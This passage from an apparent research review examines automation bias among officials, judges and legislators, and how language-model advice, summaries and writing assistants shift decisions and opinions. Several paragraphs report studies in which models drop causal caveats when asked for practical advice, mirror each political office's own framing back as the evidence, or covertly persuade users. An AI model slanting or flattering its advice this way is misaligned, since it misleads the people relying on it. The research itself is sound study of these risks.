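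*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers another explanation. It lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs, who earn more by finishing quickly. They were given tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Among studies in which specialists did a task from their own work, four found no automation bias and three found much weaker evidence of it. The survey's subgroups of studies that found bias add up to ten instead of nine, so the exact counts deserve little weight, but the pattern is plausible. If it holds, experiments with online workers overstate how often officials follow wrong advice.

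The Dutch citizens do not fit this pattern. They were not specialists and had nothing at stake, yet they followed the algorithm's advice no more than the consultants'. The effort of checking may matter more than expertise. In the school board experiments, checking was easy because the evidence against the score was in the same small table as the score. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

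If effort is the main cause, the results are less contradictory than they look. People are more likely to notice a bad score when the evidence against it is right beside it than when they would have to search for it. The assistant with the housing bill had forty pages to search. This explanation is still a guess, but repeating the school board experiment with forty-page personnel files would test it.

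### What happens without real stakes

A vignette is a short invented case that participants read and decide. Researchers can change one detail at a time, such as a surname, which no real school board would allow. But nobody loses a job as a result, and participants who decide badly lose at most a few euros. These low stakes could distort results in either direction. Participants may be careless because little depends on their answer, or they may take more care over a single unusual case than they would over the fortieth file of the day.

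Small payments also cannot reproduce the pressure on officials, who have to explain themselves mainly when they override the software. Anonymous participants don't have this reason to defer, so experiments with them probably make overriding look easier than it is. Participants may also hide prejudices that would affect their decisions at work, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected some civil servants might have done.

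Wrong advice is also far more common in these experiments than it would be in any system worth buying. The aircraft advice was wrong about half the time, and the score for the Dutch teachers always conflicted with the written evaluations. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who report that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A participant who sees several bad recommendations in ten minutes has much more reason to stay alert than an official who has seen two hundred good ones in a row. None of these experiments lasted long enough for participants to get into the habit of trusting the system.

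Finally, all of these experiments tested what people do with advice they have received. Kahn and colleagues note that they could not measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The school board saw all three teachers and both sources of evidence about each, so the experiment did not test whether its members would notice that a teacher had been left out. The member failed to notice an omission of this kind when she never learned about clause 14.

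## What do officials do with algorithmic advice in real agencies and courts?

Unlike most participants in experiments, officials at work have long practice with one system, a queue of cases and a supervisor. They are harder to study in one respect, because an agency usually knows only how often its staff rejected the software's advice, not which advice was wrong. Experimenters know which advice was wrong because they wrote it.

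### Why a low override rate proves little

The override rate alone doesn't show how well staff catch bad recommendations. Suppose two housing offices each receive 1,000 recommendations on rent support, and staff in each override 20 of them, or 2%. In the first office, 20 recommendations are wrong and staff catch them all. In the second, 200 are wrong, so staff miss at least 180.

Even in the second office, automation bias is only one possible explanation. A clerk may see that a recommendation is wrong and accept it anyway, because rejecting it means filling in a form and explaining herself to her manager. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the EU institutions' data protection authority, warns that staff may fear the consequences of an override, particularly if the system later proves right. Training in the limits of AI might help a clerk who trusts the software too much,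 but it would not help one who accepts a recommendation she knows is wrong.

In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a program called HART that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers often followed the rating when they decided whether to charge a suspect or offer a place on a rehabilitation programme. In its briefing, the EDPS calls this "a classic case of automation bias", but officers would also have agreed with the ratings often if the ratings were usually sensible. To support its claim, the EDPS would have to show that officers followed ratings that other evidence contradicted.

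Researchers can learn more about how officials use algorithmic advice from staggered introductions, randomised trials and software faults. If a government introduces a tool in some districts a year before others, researchers can compare how decisions change in the two groups. If a court shows a judge the score in a random half of cases, the halves should otherwise be alike, so a consistent difference in decisions comes from the score. Both designs measure how much advice changes decisions, but not whether officials followed advice they should have rejected. Researchers can use a software fault to check that, if someone can later work out what the correct advice would have been.

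### Poland's job centres

Poland began sorting unemployed people by algorithm in 2014. At job centres in almost 350 towns and cities, a clerk interviewed each person and chose the answers from fixed lists, including one of 22 possible obstacles to finding work. Software combined these answers with registration data such as age, gender and disability, and assigned the person to one of three profiles, though the clerk had the final say. People in the second profile could get the most help. About a third of people were placed in the third profile, and in practice they got very little.

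AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics showing that clerks overrode just under 1% of the computer's results. By another count, they corrected fewer than 4%. Most lacked the time to think about each decision and feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned an override. Clerks had to justify a profile only if it differed from the computer's.

These rates are weaker evidence of automation bias than they seem, because many staff appear to have had a low opinion of the system. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. Whoever answered for each centre may not have spoken for its clerks, but a centre whose staff trusted the computer too much is unlikely to have called it useless.

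The clerks also had no good reason to think the advice was excellent. The ministry tuned the scoring formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, and later changed the target to 70% and 15%. It did not estimate anyone's chances of finding a job. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be put in the third profile. Clerks who accepted these results passed on any discrimination in them, whether they believed in the profiles or just wanted to get through the queue.

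The override rate also missed some of the clerks' independence. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, describes three ways of working. Many clerks let the computer decide, others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the jobseeker expected. Clerks entered the interview answers themselves, so they could choose answers that led to the profile they wanted, and the records would show that they agreed with the computer.

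*How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, argues that research on oversight has focused on the mental limits of individual staff and neglected their circumstances. It groups the influences on caseworkers under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. In Poland, circumstances seem to explain more than excessive trust does, though nobody has separated the two precisely.

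The system ended for a different reason. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have defined the data the system used, and that the government had no power to do so by itself. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

### Reasons needed only for saying no

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The department told the ICO, Britain's information regulator, that the tool applies rules to immigration records and recommends which action staff should consider next. This saves staff from searching for cases themselves. The tool's training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and cases under the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in Britain.

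Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes these materials, which the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. They confirm that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group later set out its evidence in a complaint (Privacy International, 2025).

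The department could defend the first rule, since reasons for rejections help it find and repair bad rules. But it would learn more by also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances, where undetected errors would be. The immigration records are far from reliable. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which they listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

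The group suspects that officials with targets and backlogs approve recommendations without much thought. The design certainly makes this easier, but the training materials describe buttons and forms, not what officials decide. Testing the suspicion would require at least the rate at which officials accept recommendations. IPIC is therefore good evidence that a government made it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it, but weak evidence of how its officials responded.

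### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Thousands of Dutch parents wrongly lost childcare benefits and had to pay back money they had already spent, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes the risk model that the tax authorities had used since 2013 to select applications for checking. The model gave each application a score, partly based on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official examined the applications with the highest scores but did not learn why they had scored highly.

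Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider the scandal an illustration of their theory that a machine can serve as a "moral buffer", making officials feel less responsible for a decision, and that its apparent neutrality may seem to justify prejudices they already hold. Both effects are plausible here. An official who opens a file because a computer marked it as risky, without being able to see why, may well read an ordinary mistake as a sign of fraud.

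But automation bias explains only part of the harm. The model selected files but did not set the penalty. The authorities read the law to mean that parents could lose the entire benefit over a small error, such as failing to prove that they had paid their full share of the costs. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Separate anti-fraud teams also treated all the parents at a suspected childcare agency as suspects, which required no risk score. In 2020, a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself, which had passed the law.

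An official who distrusted every score would have checked different families but would still have had to apply the same harsh rule to any family with an error. Finding out how much the scores added would require knowing how the same officials treated similar files that reached them by another route.

### Screeners who corrected faulty scores

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, behaved very differently from the Polish clerks. They decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 a program has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records on the family. The program predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home or become the subject of another report. If the placement score is 18 or higher, the screen shows a "mandatory screen-in" label, and staff need a supervisor's approval to leave the report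 uninvestigated.

The county later discovered that some scores were wrong, mainly because database queries had returned zeros instead of the real values. Most of the errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the screeners did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 and excluded those that the law required staff to investigate.

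The screeners took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different kinds. They investigated 71% of the reports whose correct score qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58%.

The screeners also used their own judgement, apparently noticing real problems that the faulty score concealed and so avoiding many omission errors. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, but only around 30% of the others. They investigated reports that deserved the mandatory label about equally often regardless of the score shown, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports in the 11–15 range, compared with 15% of the others.

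Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. Except in the top range, they investigated overestimated reports about as often as correctly scored ones. They investigated 66% of all reports with a mandatory label and 57% of those given the label by mistake. Staff would have investigated many of these mislabelled reports without any score, so the 57% is not a rate of over-reliance. A caseworker may also think it safer to visit a family unnecessarily than to miss a child in danger.

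The result could look better than it really was. Some scores differed because information about a family had changed as its case developed. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, the report could look underestimated because staff had investigated it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores much less than the database fault did. They also found no sign that staff followed the label in a way that widened racial gaps, or followed it less for wealthier neighbourhoods.

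The researchers could not test why the screeners did so well, but after discussing it with county staff they suggested several possible reasons. The screeners had heard the call and could open the original records, where the correct information still appeared. They had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool also gave them a number without an explanation, which may have encouraged them to read the records. An explanation might have helped them spot the zeros, or it might have made them think they no longer needed to check.

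Allegheny was not a complete exception. *From satisficing to artificing*, by Thea Snow, draws on interviews with public servants who used algorithmic tools. Most often they combined the tool with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Some ignored the tool, and few deferred to it. However, interviews are a weak way to detect deference, because people who accept advice without thinking may not realise it or may not want to admit it. The Polish clerks, for example, would probably have seemed independent in an interview because they had a low opinion of their system.

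### Judges and risk scores

American courts introduced risk scores partly in the hope that judges would jail fewer people. Studies of pretrial scores have found either no effect on incarceration or a smaller one than reformers wanted. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute much of this shortfall to wide differences in how closely judges follow the recommendations.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a defendant's risk score when setting bail. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the default became release without a money payment, though judges could depart from it. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that the gap between black and white defendants widened afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise the two causes. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often, so white defendants were more likely to benefit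 from the lenient default. Judges also overrode the recommendation more often when a low-risk or moderate-risk defendant was black.

This resembles selective adherence, although judges also see case details that a score leaves out. A judge who overrode the default mainly for black defendants would still look more independent in the override statistics than a colleague who applied it to everyone.

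Albright's later paper on Kentucky, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation made judges more lenient, beyond what they learned from the score. She argues that the recommendation protects their reputation. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it, a defence unavailable to a judge who overrode it. Elected officials have good reason to value this protection.

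From 2002, Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies such as theft, fraud and drug offences, and recommended alternatives to prison for those with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. An early version of the study also reported that racial gaps grew in the courts that appeared to rely on the scores most.

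Age explains some of the overrides. Young people reoffend more often, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy and continued to do so. These decisions were errors if the score is the standard, but the judges could reply that it estimates only how likely a person is to reoffend, while a sentence must also reflect how much blame a nineteen-year-old deserves.

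In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge deciding on pretrial release saw the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores with a recommendation, in only some cases. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 1,900 cases and found that seeing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There were hints that it made the judge less harsh towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, which would have widened an existing gap between the sexes. It had little effect on racial differences.

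A trial like this rules out many alternative explanations, but with so few judges taking part, its results can't tell us much about judges in general. A small average effect could mean that the judge ignored the assessment or already agreed with it in most cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found that the recommendations did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that the algorithm would have done worse than the judge if it had decided alone. On that evidence, a judge who often set the recommendation aside lost little accuracy by doing so.

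The courts' nearest equivalent to Allegheny's database fault comes from Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the sentence recommended by the state's guidelines. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to go along with ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. These were human errors, so trust in machines cannot explain why judges accepted them.

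### Time saved and errors missed

Large trials of generative AI in government offices have so far produced more evidence about speed than about judgement. In late 2024 the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts emails, searches files and summarises meetings. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the government's 2025 report on the trial.

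The minutes saved could come from faster typing or from less careful reading. A civil servant who forwards a summary with a missing paragraph also saves time, and will sincerely report it. To tell which, the government would have needed to check a sample of the finished documents against their sources, and ideally to have randomly assigned some staff to work without the assistant.

### When officials defer

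The contrast between Poland and Allegheny suggests that the difficulty of overriding an algorithm does not fully explain whether officials defer to it. Polish clerks had to justify overrides in writing and almost never made them. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override, yet they left a third of the "mandatory" reports uninvestigated.

The timing of the supervisor's involvement may matter. In Allegheny, a supervisor approved the override beforehand and so shared responsibility for it. A Polish clerk decided alone and worried about what a supervisor might say afterwards. Albright likewise attributes the Kentucky results to judges feeling safer from blame when a recommendation supported their decision. An agency that wants staff to override advice they honestly disagree with could keep the supervisor's prior approval and promise not to penalise anyone for a reasonable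 override that turns out badly.

Independent evidence probably matters more. The screeners had the caller's account, the original records and the time to use them. The Polish clerk had a person across the desk but very little time, and the form reduced the person's answers to items on a list. This fits the school board experiments, in which participants could easily see the evidence against the score. It also suggests that an agency should be careful about removing source material once a tool has summarised it, even if staff seldom open it.

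Staff also differ in what they think the tool is for. Snow found that their use of it depended on whether they understood it, how they regarded human judgement, whether they saw value in the tool, whether they had a chance to modify it, and whether it matched their expectations. Virginia's judges clearly saw their task as including mercy as well as prediction, which gave them a reason to depart from an accurate score. Officials whose whole job is to sort people into the same three categories the computer uses have fewer such reasons.

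These places differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to establish a cause. It is also unclear how long officials stay independent of the scores. Allegheny's screeners had learned to read the records before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would catch the same errors. Virginia's judges relied on their scores less over time, but they too had learned to sentence without them.

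## Do the findings apply to elected members and language models?

The clerks, screeners and judges in the field studies received a score or a category, usually for one kind of case they handled every day. A member who uses a language model receives paragraphs. The subject changes from day to day, an aide may have typed the request, and her party may already have told her how to vote. Results on risk scores may therefore not apply to her.

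Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gave elected members advice from AI and recorded what they did with it. Bromo, Gambacciani and Pinto, of the universities of Oxford and Bologna, have called for papers on how AI affects amendments, speeches and the routines of parliamentary staff. They expect the first articles to appear early in 2028. For now, the best evidence comes from people who are not politicians but did tasks like a politician's, such as dividing a budget or arguing for a policy.

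### Advice with no right answer

Researchers can calculate over-reliance only if they know which advice was wrong. That is easy to tell when a draft cites a law that does not exist, but much harder with the summary of the housing bill. A tenants' group would call the summary wrong because it omits clause 14, while a landlords' association might call it a fair account of what matters. An experimenter who counted it as wrong advice would be taking the tenants' side.

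A text can also influence its readers without containing a false sentence. It can leave out an argument, present only two of five options, or adopt one side's description of the problem. "Landlords may check payment histories" and "landlords may look through tenants' records" could both describe clause 14 accurately but leave readers with different impressions.

Language models often leave out doubts when asked for practical advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, statistics from six invented cases about organisations adopting AI. In each case two things occurred together, but nothing showed that one caused the other. The models pointed this out in 92% to 100% of their answers when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when it asked for practical advice. A short request to reconsider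 restored most of the warnings, so the models had been able to give them. A member who asks whether rent caps worked abroad, and what she should therefore propose, is asking for practical advice, the kind of answer that usually lacked the warning.

Models can also adopt the framing of the person who asks. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes a small test in which a model answered two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of a politician in Germany's centre-left SPD and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model told the first office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the second that it favoured caution, each time with medium confidence. AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also stated different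 worries, which may have mattered more. Similar changes did not have this effect in some of its other tests. Still, each office would have received its own opinion back as a finding about the evidence. Selective adherence is hard to detect in such a case because the reader never sees advice she would want to reject.

Researchers can measure influence without deciding who is right. They can randomly assign people different briefings and compare their final positions. They can ask landlords' and tenants' groups for their ten best arguments each and count how many from each side appear in a summary. Eight from one side and three from the other would suggest a slant. They can also count how many remedies people consider with and without a model, and check whether separate offices arrive at the same ones.

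These measures are harder to interpret than an error rate. A good briefing ought to change some minds, and a summary that gives weak and strong arguments equal space isn't necessarily fair. A change in what people say may also not predict what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 people, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. AI persuaded some participants to sign real petitions or give money to charity, but the researchers found no evidence that its effects on attitudes correlated with its effects on actions. A member who tells a researcher that she has changed her mind about a clause might still vote as before.

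### What politicians ask chatbots

Most of what is known about politicians' own use of chatbots comes from interviews and information requests. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot unsorted ideas, asks for two or three more, thinks about the answer and repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister.

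In Britain, the magazine *New Scientist* obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, an elected MP who was then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT. One was why small and medium-sized businesses were so slow to adopt AI. People disagree about the answer, and a minister who accepts the first few causes on a list may never consider policies that address the others. But the questions alone don't show whether the answers influenced any of his decisions.

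Politicians may respond to advice differently from the volunteers in most experiments. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises a study in which 70 national security professionals relied less on an algorithm's advice than 301 lay people did, and gave little weight to advice from any source. The civil servants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's study also followed an algorithm less often than they followed consultants. A member who has worked on housing for twenty years might give advice on it just as little weight. But she also votes on fisheries, data protection and hundreds of other subjects, and she probably knows little more about most of them than the lay people did.

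Where members vote as their party recommends, a slanted briefing may not change an ordinary member's vote, but it could affect a hundred votes if it reaches the adviser who writes the party's recommendation. An experiment that tested only members would miss the briefing's effect on that adviser.

Human advice is slanted too. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) points out that members rely on staff, party analysts, lobbyists and think tanks who filter and frame information for them. The New Zealand Initiative's *Smart Support for Councillors* (2025) argues for AI on these grounds. Local councillors, most of them part-time, often get hundreds of pages from full-time officials just days before a vote and have no independent advice. Even a slanted model could help such a councillor if its slant differs from the officials', but it would help much less if the officials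 had used the same model to write their report.

### A partisan chatbot and a mayor's budget

The experiment closest to a politician's job is in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 299 Americans recruited online, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a mayor and divide money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Participants proposed a split, submitted it to a chatbot for comment, exchanged at least three messages with it and then made a final decision. They did not know that the researchers had randomly assigned them a chatbot with liberal instructions, conservative instructions or neither.

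Participants moved towards the chatbot's politics even when these differed from their own. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points of the budget and welfare by 2.7, and gave 5.5 points more to veterans and 3.0 more to public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and veterans by 1.8, and gave 5.0 more to education and 3.4 more to welfare. The changes of five points or more were statistically significant compared with the neutral-chatbot group, but the smaller ones could be due to chance.

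The chatbots influenced participants mainly through framing. All three used similar persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but the conservative one stressed citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one stressed a fairer society and vulnerable residents. Both seemed to make few factual errors. About 54% of the participants with a partisan chatbot recognised its bias. There was no sign that this protected them from its influence, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

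Even the neutral chatbot may have influenced people. In a second task, participants used the same chatbots to learn about obscure topics, such as a wildlife law from 1900. On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. The shift could come from a bias in the model, or people may have liked these policies once they understood them.

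Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects, and the participants playing mayor faced no objections from voters, colleagues or a treasurer. The study also used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Newer models are probably more persuasive, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive than expert humans. The paper also warns that lobbying firms with the most capable AI could defeat rivals with stronger arguments.

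The partisan chatbots had instructions to take sides, but most commercial products presumably do not. The ordinary slant of these products is hard to establish. According to *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), it depends on the test. Models looked progressive on the general questions of a Swiss voting-advice website but centrist on proposals that had gone to a popular vote. Bias can also affect which texts a model will write. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a paper on that year's Swedish election, notes that a system may readily discuss a policy but refuse to write a short persuasive post about it. If a model refused more often for one side, that side's members would get less help.

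### Assistants that suggest the next idea

Writing assistants influence people while they are still working out what to say. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that favoured social media, and others had one that opposed it. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that, compared with people who wrote without AI, both groups were twice as likely to take their assistant's side. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

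Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues have since found the same pattern in two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, published as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (2026). Most participants did not notice the assistant's bias or its influence on them. Autocomplete suggestions shifted attitudes more than similar arguments shown as ordinary text. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the shift was almost half a point on a five-point scale and appeared even among people who accepted none of the suggested words. Deleting the model's sentences may therefore not remove its influence.

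*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. Participants used real judgement and accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the AI assistant had chosen which ideas they saw, so they never judged the ones it left out. In the housing example, the assistant might well have rejected an amendment he disliked, yet he would still not have thought of a duty to offer mediation. The study did not strictly establish cause and effect, and because its AI assistant was deliberately opinionated, the effect may be weaker with ordinary predictive text.

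### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In the experiments described so far, participants had to discuss or write about a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one that worked like ChatGPT and gave it to 3,160 registered voters in three American states. After four weeks, they instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

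Eight weeks of covert persuasion by the chatbot shifted users' attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly shifted another group's attitudes ten times as much. The covert effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. Four in ten users in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But the attitudes of users who did encounter the chatbot's arguments shifted only slightly more, probably because a passing remark is less convincing than a full discussion.

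These results are the best reason to doubt that a company could quietly change a nation's politics through its chatbot. They are less reassuring about legislatures, because most people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot, while a parliamentary assistant may ask about policy all day and want a page-long answer each time.

A smaller test within the same study more closely resembles a briefing. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. Those who heard the praise were 0.168 standard deviations more favourable towards social media than the others, and still 0.101 more favourable three weeks later. The effect was about half that of open persuasion. A committee vote may well come within three weeks of a briefing.

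### Summaries of what the public said

Members also rely on summaries to learn what citizens think, and governments now use AI to produce them. Consult, a tool built by the UK government, sorted thousands of consultation responses into themes in about two hours for £240. Experts spent 22 hours checking the result, according to Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025). Consult agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams agreed only 55% of the time. This is a good result for the tool, and shows how much human summaries depend on who writes them. However, some of the agreement between Consult and the analysts could be deference if the analysts saw the tool's answers before giving their own.

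The tool also did well on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives it an F1 score of 0.76, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed themes. The tool's mistakes hardly changed the ranking of themes. That ranking helps show what most people want, but it would look the same if the tool had missed the only response that pointed out a dangerous gap in the rules. The median human review took 23 seconds, enough to check a label but hardly enough to think about an unusual argument.

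In 2025, Canada's government used four language models to analyse 64,600 responses about its AI strategy. BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* reports that staff checked and refined the analysis, but the official summary took some of its text directly from the models' output. The law professor Michael Geist argued in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026) that the government had omitted information about the results.

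A later audit came close to counting omitted arguments. Mahajan's *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI mediated public consultation* compared the meaning of 5,253 records on two of the topics with the sentences in the official summaries. On average, the summaries covered the submissions better than random text of the same length, but whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the software used for the comparison. The poorly covered submissions were concentrated in certain areas, especially criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and its oversight. A member who read only the summary could have underestimated how many people were hostile to the strategy's subject.

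The audit cannot show that the models caused these gaps, because civil servants also edited the text and might have left out the same complaints anyway. Similarity of meaning is only a rough guide to fairness, since a good summary may give little space to a point that few people made.

### Letters from people who do not exist

The largest experiment on legislators tested whether their offices answer AI-written letters as often as human-written ones. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and used these to train GPT-3, then the most advanced language model, to write hundreds more. They sent about 35,000 emails, some by students and some by the model, to 7,200 American state legislators. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, they report that reply rates differed by only two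 percentage points overall and not at all on three of the issues.

Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports that human-written letters got more replies than AI-written ones on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some offices noticed that something was wrong. One replied to "Rebecca", who had described herself as a single father, to ask whether that was really her name.

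A reply does not show that anyone believed the letter, let alone that it changed a vote. An office that answers every email would reply to both kinds of letter at the same rate, even if its staff recognised every fake. The experiment shows only that machine-written letters took up nearly as much of legislators' attention as human ones. GPT-3 is now outdated, and a current model would be unlikely to describe a letter-writer named Rebecca as a father, so the small gap in reply rates found in 2020 has probably shrunk.

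Real constituents use AI too, and it can change how others see them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. A model then wrote a version of each, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. But other people who read both versions rated the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs as 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. They also rated the AI-assisted paragraphs as more alike. A member who reads a hundred such letters about clause 14 might conclude that her voters are angrier about the policy than they are, though readers in the study detected slightly less anger in the writers'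 tone.

Some members have started to discount these letters. In *Arguing with the machine*, McCabe, an elected representative who answers his own email, refuses to treat "machine-generated political manifestos" as genuine contact with constituents. That is a reasonable response to large numbers of fake letters, but it could also lead members to ignore people who need help with writing. Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers much more likely to pass for native English speakers, which a tenant with poor English might value. Researchers on a project described by the Social Science Research Council plan to study whether people who know about AI-written mail feel that their representatives value their letters less.

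### Learning the job

The Rome officials' worry about junior staff applies to political knowledge as well as procedure. An assistant who summarises fifty housing bills learns where drafters tend to put a controversial clause, and may not learn this from only forwarding summaries.

Measured evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can turn into cancer. Before its introduction, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found one in 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The doctors were also experienced and could lose a skill they already had, whereas the worry about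 junior parliamentary staff is that they will never acquire the relevant skills.

Two experiments suggest that advice can change the judgements people make before they see any further advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants who constantly received an algorithm's risk assessments began to imitate them in their own first estimates. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, and became more biased after working with a biased AI. Someone who imitates a good algorithm may be learning from it. Imitation is more worrying on contested questions, where a newly hired legislative assistant could learn from a model which clauses to treat as important and mistake that for professional experience.

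Reading a bill for its politics is a different skill from spotting a growth on a screen, and nobody seems to have measured whether parliamentary staff are losing that skill. Staff also move to new work when software takes over the old, and they may learn more from talking to tenants and landlords than from summarising their submissions. A legislature would find it hard to notice a loss of skill while the tool was running, and might discover it only when staff had to work without the tool, as could have happened at the parliament whose supplier switched off its model.

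## Which design measures reduce uncritical acceptance?

A parliament can try to reduce uncritical acceptance of AI output by changing its AI tools, training its staff or changing the rules for accepting an AI draft. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but mostly with online volunteers and questions that had a right answer. None of the experiments described here took place in a legislature or followed public servants through their ordinary work.

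### When people and AI do worse together

Adding a human reviewer does not always improve the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small difference by the usual conventions.

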